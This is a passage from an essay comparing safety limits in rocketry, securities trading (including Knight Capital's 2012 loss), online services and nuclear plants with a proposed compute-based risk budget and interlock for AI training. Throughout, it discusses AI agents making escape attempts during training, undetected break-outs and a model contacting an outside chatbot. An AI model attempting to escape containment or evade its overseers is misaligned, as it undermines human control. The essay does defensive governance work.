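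Safety officers on the ground used to send the command to abort a rocket's flight. Many rockets now carry computers that track the rocket's position and trigger an abort automatically. SpaceX began relying on such a system for its Falcon 9 in 2017. An onboard system keeps working if the radio link fails, but it has to be separate from the computers that steer the rocket, because a fault in those may be the reason for the abort.

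For the most dangerous flights, the safety system must have a designed reliability of 0.999 with 95% confidence. By the rule of three, demonstrating this with whole-system tests alone would take about 3,000 successes in a row. Companies instead combine tests of the parts with analysis of the design, as engineers do for interlocks in chemical plants. Flight records can't confirm the casualty estimates. Even if 1,000 launches each carried the maximum allowed risk, the expected total would be only 0.1 casualties, so a record with no casualties would be likely whether or not the estimates were right.

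SpaceX's Starship lost control during its first full test flight in April 2023. The safety system detected the problem and fired its explosives as designed, but the charges were too weak, and the vehicle stayed in one piece for roughly 40 seconds. A laboratory that tested only whether its cluster received a stop command could miss a similar fault, in which the command arrives but doesn't stop the training run quickly enough.

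After an abort, nobody can reset the rocket, and the company has to investigate. It normally can't fly again until the FAA accepts its corrective actions or determines that another flight wouldn't endanger the public. In September 2023, the FAA closed its review of the Starship flight with 63 corrective actions. SpaceX carried out the investigation itself under FAA oversight, so the system isn't fully independent, but the company couldn't approve its own return to flight. OpenAI was able to approve its own restarts, and did so after both of its 2026 pauses.

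### Securities trading

A stockbroker's computers can send thousands of orders a second, and a fault can bankrupt the firm before anyone notices. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5. It requires brokers that connect directly to an exchange to block any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital limit. Brokers must also reject orders that look like mistakes, such as duplicates or orders of an implausible size.

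The check happens before an order reaches the exchange. If a customer has a $10 million limit and $9.5 million of orders already count towards it, the check automatically blocks a new order for $600,000. Reserving compute before each training interval works on the same principle.

Each broker, not the SEC, sets the limits based on a customer's finances and trading, and can change them during the day. But the broker must keep the controls under its direct and exclusive control, with narrow exceptions, so that a customer can't loosen them. In a laboratory, the research team is in the customer's position. The broker must also review the controls every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

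#### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The rule had been in force for about a year when Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The SEC explained what happened in its 2013 order against the firm.

Knight was installing new software on eight servers, and a technician missed one. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using years earlier but never deleted. When the market opened, the eighth server ran Power Peg, which no longer detected when an order was complete and so kept sending more orders. The server turned 212 customer orders into about four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of some shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it didn't own.

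Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alarms and nobody acted on them. During the emergency, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Those servers then started to run Power Peg too, which increased the losses.

Knight had set a maximum position of $2 million for the account that collected the unwanted shares, but hadn't linked this limit to any automatic control. Staff followed positions on a screen that didn't display the limits or raise alerts. At that morning's average pace, the account would have passed $2 million in about a second.

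An automatic block on that account could have prevented nearly all of the damage, even if no one had understood the bug. This is probably the best real example of the difference between a budget that is only recorded in a spreadsheet and one that is enforced by an interlock. It also suggests that people under pressure can make a fault worse by repairing the wrong thing, so the safest first response is usually to stop everything, then investigate.

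The case also shows the weakness of self-enforcement. Knight was the broker, the trader and the owner of the controls, and no outsider tested whether its limit worked. The SEC fined Knight $12 million more than a year later, in its first case under the rule. By then, Knight had raised $400 million from investors to survive and had merged with another firm.

### Online services

Google's engineers use an error budget to decide how much unreliability to tolerate. They begin with a target for how often a service should work, and whatever is left over is the budget. For a target of 99.9% over 30 days:

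Error budget = 0.1% × 30 × 24 × 60 minutes = 43.2 minutes

A 99.99% availability target allows about 4.3 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Large services often count failed requests instead of minutes, because a fault may affect only some users. With ten million requests a month and a 99.9% target, 10,000 can fail.

The error budget exists to settle a standing disagreement between developers, who want to release new features, and the engineers who keep the service running, who know that most changes carry some risk of breaking it. Under a sample policy in Google's *The Site Reliability Workbook* (2018), releases continue while the service is within its target. Once the service has used up its error budget for the previous four weeks, the team stops all releases except urgent repairs and security fixes until the service is back within the target. A senior executive settles disputes.

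The release freeze gives developers a reason to care about reliability, because poor work delays their own releases. A laboratory's budget could have a similar effect if it stopped hazardous training runs after too many escape attempts. Researchers would then want training environments that don't reward such attempts.

The workbook also recommends alarms based on how fast a service is using its budget. A steady rate would use up the budget in exactly 30 days. The suggested alarm for the fastest losses sounds when failures over an hour run at 14.4 times that rate, which uses 2% of the month's budget in that hour. The same threshold wouldn't suit the example laboratory, because its cluster at full speed uses the quarterly budget at 62 times the rate that would make it last the quarter, even when everything is going to plan. An alarm there should compare the rate with what the run's permit predicted.

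#### Why an error budget is meant to be spent

Google treats unused error budget as a missed opportunity to release features or take other useful risks. *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) describes an internal Google service called Chubby that was so reliable that other teams built systems that couldn't function without it. If Chubby has comfortably beaten its reliability target in a quarter, engineers deliberately shut it down for a while.

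This attitude would be dangerous if applied to a risk budget. Email service recovers after a few minutes' outage, but a serious break-out may not be reversible, so a laboratory shouldn't look for ways to use up its remaining tolerance. The radiation worker's duty to reduce dose even below the limit is a much better model.

An error budget also counts failures that have happened, whereas a risk budget counts the probability of failures that people hope will never happen. The laboratory could combine the two by counting near misses. It estimates that a full quarter's training should produce one serious escape attempt on average, so it could freeze hazardous runs after the fourth attempt in a quarter. If the estimate is right, this would happen in only about 2% of quarters. If agents actually try to escape ten times as often, a full quarter's training would have a 99% chance of reaching the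 fourth attempt. Like any record of near misses, the count would be too low if some attempts went undetected.

### The five systems and AI training

The last two rows below separate what AI developers have published from the proposals for the example laboratory.

| System | Unit | Limit | Meter | Action at the limit | Who can allow a restart or an increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear repairs | Added probability of core damage | 10⁻⁵ per extension, and 30 days | Plant risk model and a clock | Staff shut the reactor down | The operator after the repair. The NRC after a breach of a safety limit |
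| Radiation work | Dose | 50 millisieverts a year in the United States | Badges, air samples and medical tests | The worker gets no more exposure that year | The limit renews yearly. The employer can approve capped exceptions |
| Rocket launches | Expected casualties | 10⁻⁴ per launch | Risk analysis beforehand, position tracking in flight | The company can't launch. In flight, a safety system ends a dangerous flight | The FAA |
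| Securities trading | Dollars of credit or capital | Set by the broker | Running total of orders | Software blocks the order | The broker, under SEC rules |
| Online services | Minutes of failure or failed requests | 43.2 minutes in 30 days for a 99.9% target | Service monitoring | The team freezes releases | The budget recovers with time. An executive settles disputes |
| AI training, published practice | No unit for a budget | None | Monitors of agents' behaviour | Some danger signals stop a job | The developer |
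| AI training, example laboratory | FLOP, derived from a probability of harm | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a quarter | Chip-hours and tokens | The interlock holds the run at its next saved state | Two people outside the research team, and the board for repeated overruns |

Only the trading system closely resembles the proposed budget interlock, because its software checks a running total and blocks further activity. The flight safety system is closer to a containment interlock, because it reacts to dangerous behaviour regardless of how much of an allowance is left. In nuclear repairs, radiation work and online services, people generally carry out the response, which they can do because the limits take hours, weeks or months to reach.

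Run C would use up the example laboratory's quarterly budget in a day and a half, so budget enforcement for training needs to act as quickly as the automatic systems and keep longer-term accounts, as the slower systems do.

### What a laboratory can copy

Running totals are the easiest feature to copy. For nuclear repairs, the limit on each extension stops a single fault from lasting too long, and the yearly total stops a series of individually acceptable extensions from adding up. A laboratory could use a cap on each run and a quarterly budget for the same two purposes.

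The practice of deciding in advance how to respond to a failure also transfers well to AI laboratories. Reactor operators know how many hours they have to shut down, and launch engineers write the abort rules before the countdown, so nobody has to weigh the loss of a rocket against the danger to a town in a few seconds. Knight Capital's staff had no such plan for a runaway server, and they improvised badly. A laboratory can write these plans even if its estimate of the hazard rate is little more than a guess.

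Independent control is harder because every industry leaves a lot to the company. Nuclear operators calculate their own deadlines and brokers set their own limits. But a nuclear operator needs the NRC's permission to use a method that isn't already approved. A similar rule might suit AI training. The laboratory would calculate its own hazard rates, since it knows its systems best, but would need an outside evaluator's agreement to change the method. A team that wanted a larger run would then have to improve its safeguards or produce better evidence, rather than switch to a more favorable formula.

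### Where the comparison breaks down

The other industries have far better failure statistics. Pumps, valves and generators fail often enough for engineers to count the failures, and exchanges handle millions of orders a day. But the most serious accidents are too rare to measure directly. The United States has 95 operating reactors (Davies, 2026, *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance*). If they had all run for 25 years without core damage, then by the rule of three, that record would exclude only core-damage rates above about 1.3 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year, which is more than ten times the NRC's guideline.

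Nuclear engineers therefore depend on combining the probabilities of smaller failures, as the example laboratory does. They know more about each part, because a plant may use the same type of pump for 40 years, while a laboratory can't learn much about a model that it replaces after a few months.

Nuclear risk models have also been through much more checking. Outside engineers review them against a published standard, and operators must update them at least every two refuelling cycles (roughly every three to four years) to match changes in the plant. The NRC visited eight sites whose operators had volunteered and concluded that those plants generally maintained their models well enough, but that some relied too much on individual engineers' knowledge. A few had left out possible types of failure or dismissed past failures without enough justification.

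Some gaps in a risk estimate become obvious only after a disaster. In 2011 a tsunami disabled most of the backup power at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. The backups had looked redundant, but a single flood could reach nearly all of them. If a mature industry can miss such a tangible shared cause of failure, an AI laboratory should expect its own estimate to omit important causes, particularly when AI agents can search for weaknesses.

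People in these industries also broadly agree on what they are counting. Engineers can establish whether a reactor core is damaged, trading losses are measured in money, and failed requests are logged. AI developers have no shared definition of a serious break-out. When OpenAI's model contacted an outside chatbot in September 2026, people could have disagreed over whether it was a containment failure or a harmless query. Two laboratories with the same numerical tolerance could therefore be accepting very different risks. At this stage, a shared list of reportable events would be more useful than a shared limit on their probability.

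The lack of an experienced regulator may be the hardest gap to fill. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has its own analysts and risk models of individual plants. At a site with one reactor, its inspectors budget 65 to 115 hours a year just to check how the operator assesses the risk of maintenance. In March 2026 the agency voted for changes that help to reduce its routine inspection hours by 38%. In *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, it cited 25 years of data on improved performance to justify the changes. No AI regulator has a record it could cite for a similar cut.

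The NRC also took years to get calculated deadlines right. American reactors first operated under fixed repair times. NRC staff accepted the industry's method for calculating longer ones in 2007, and plants could adopt a standard version from 2012. In 2016 the staff found problems with that version while reviewing applications and suspended their approval of it. A corrected version followed in 2018. A regulator of AI training could also start with fixed limits, then allow calculated extensions only for laboratories whose estimates have held up under outside checks.
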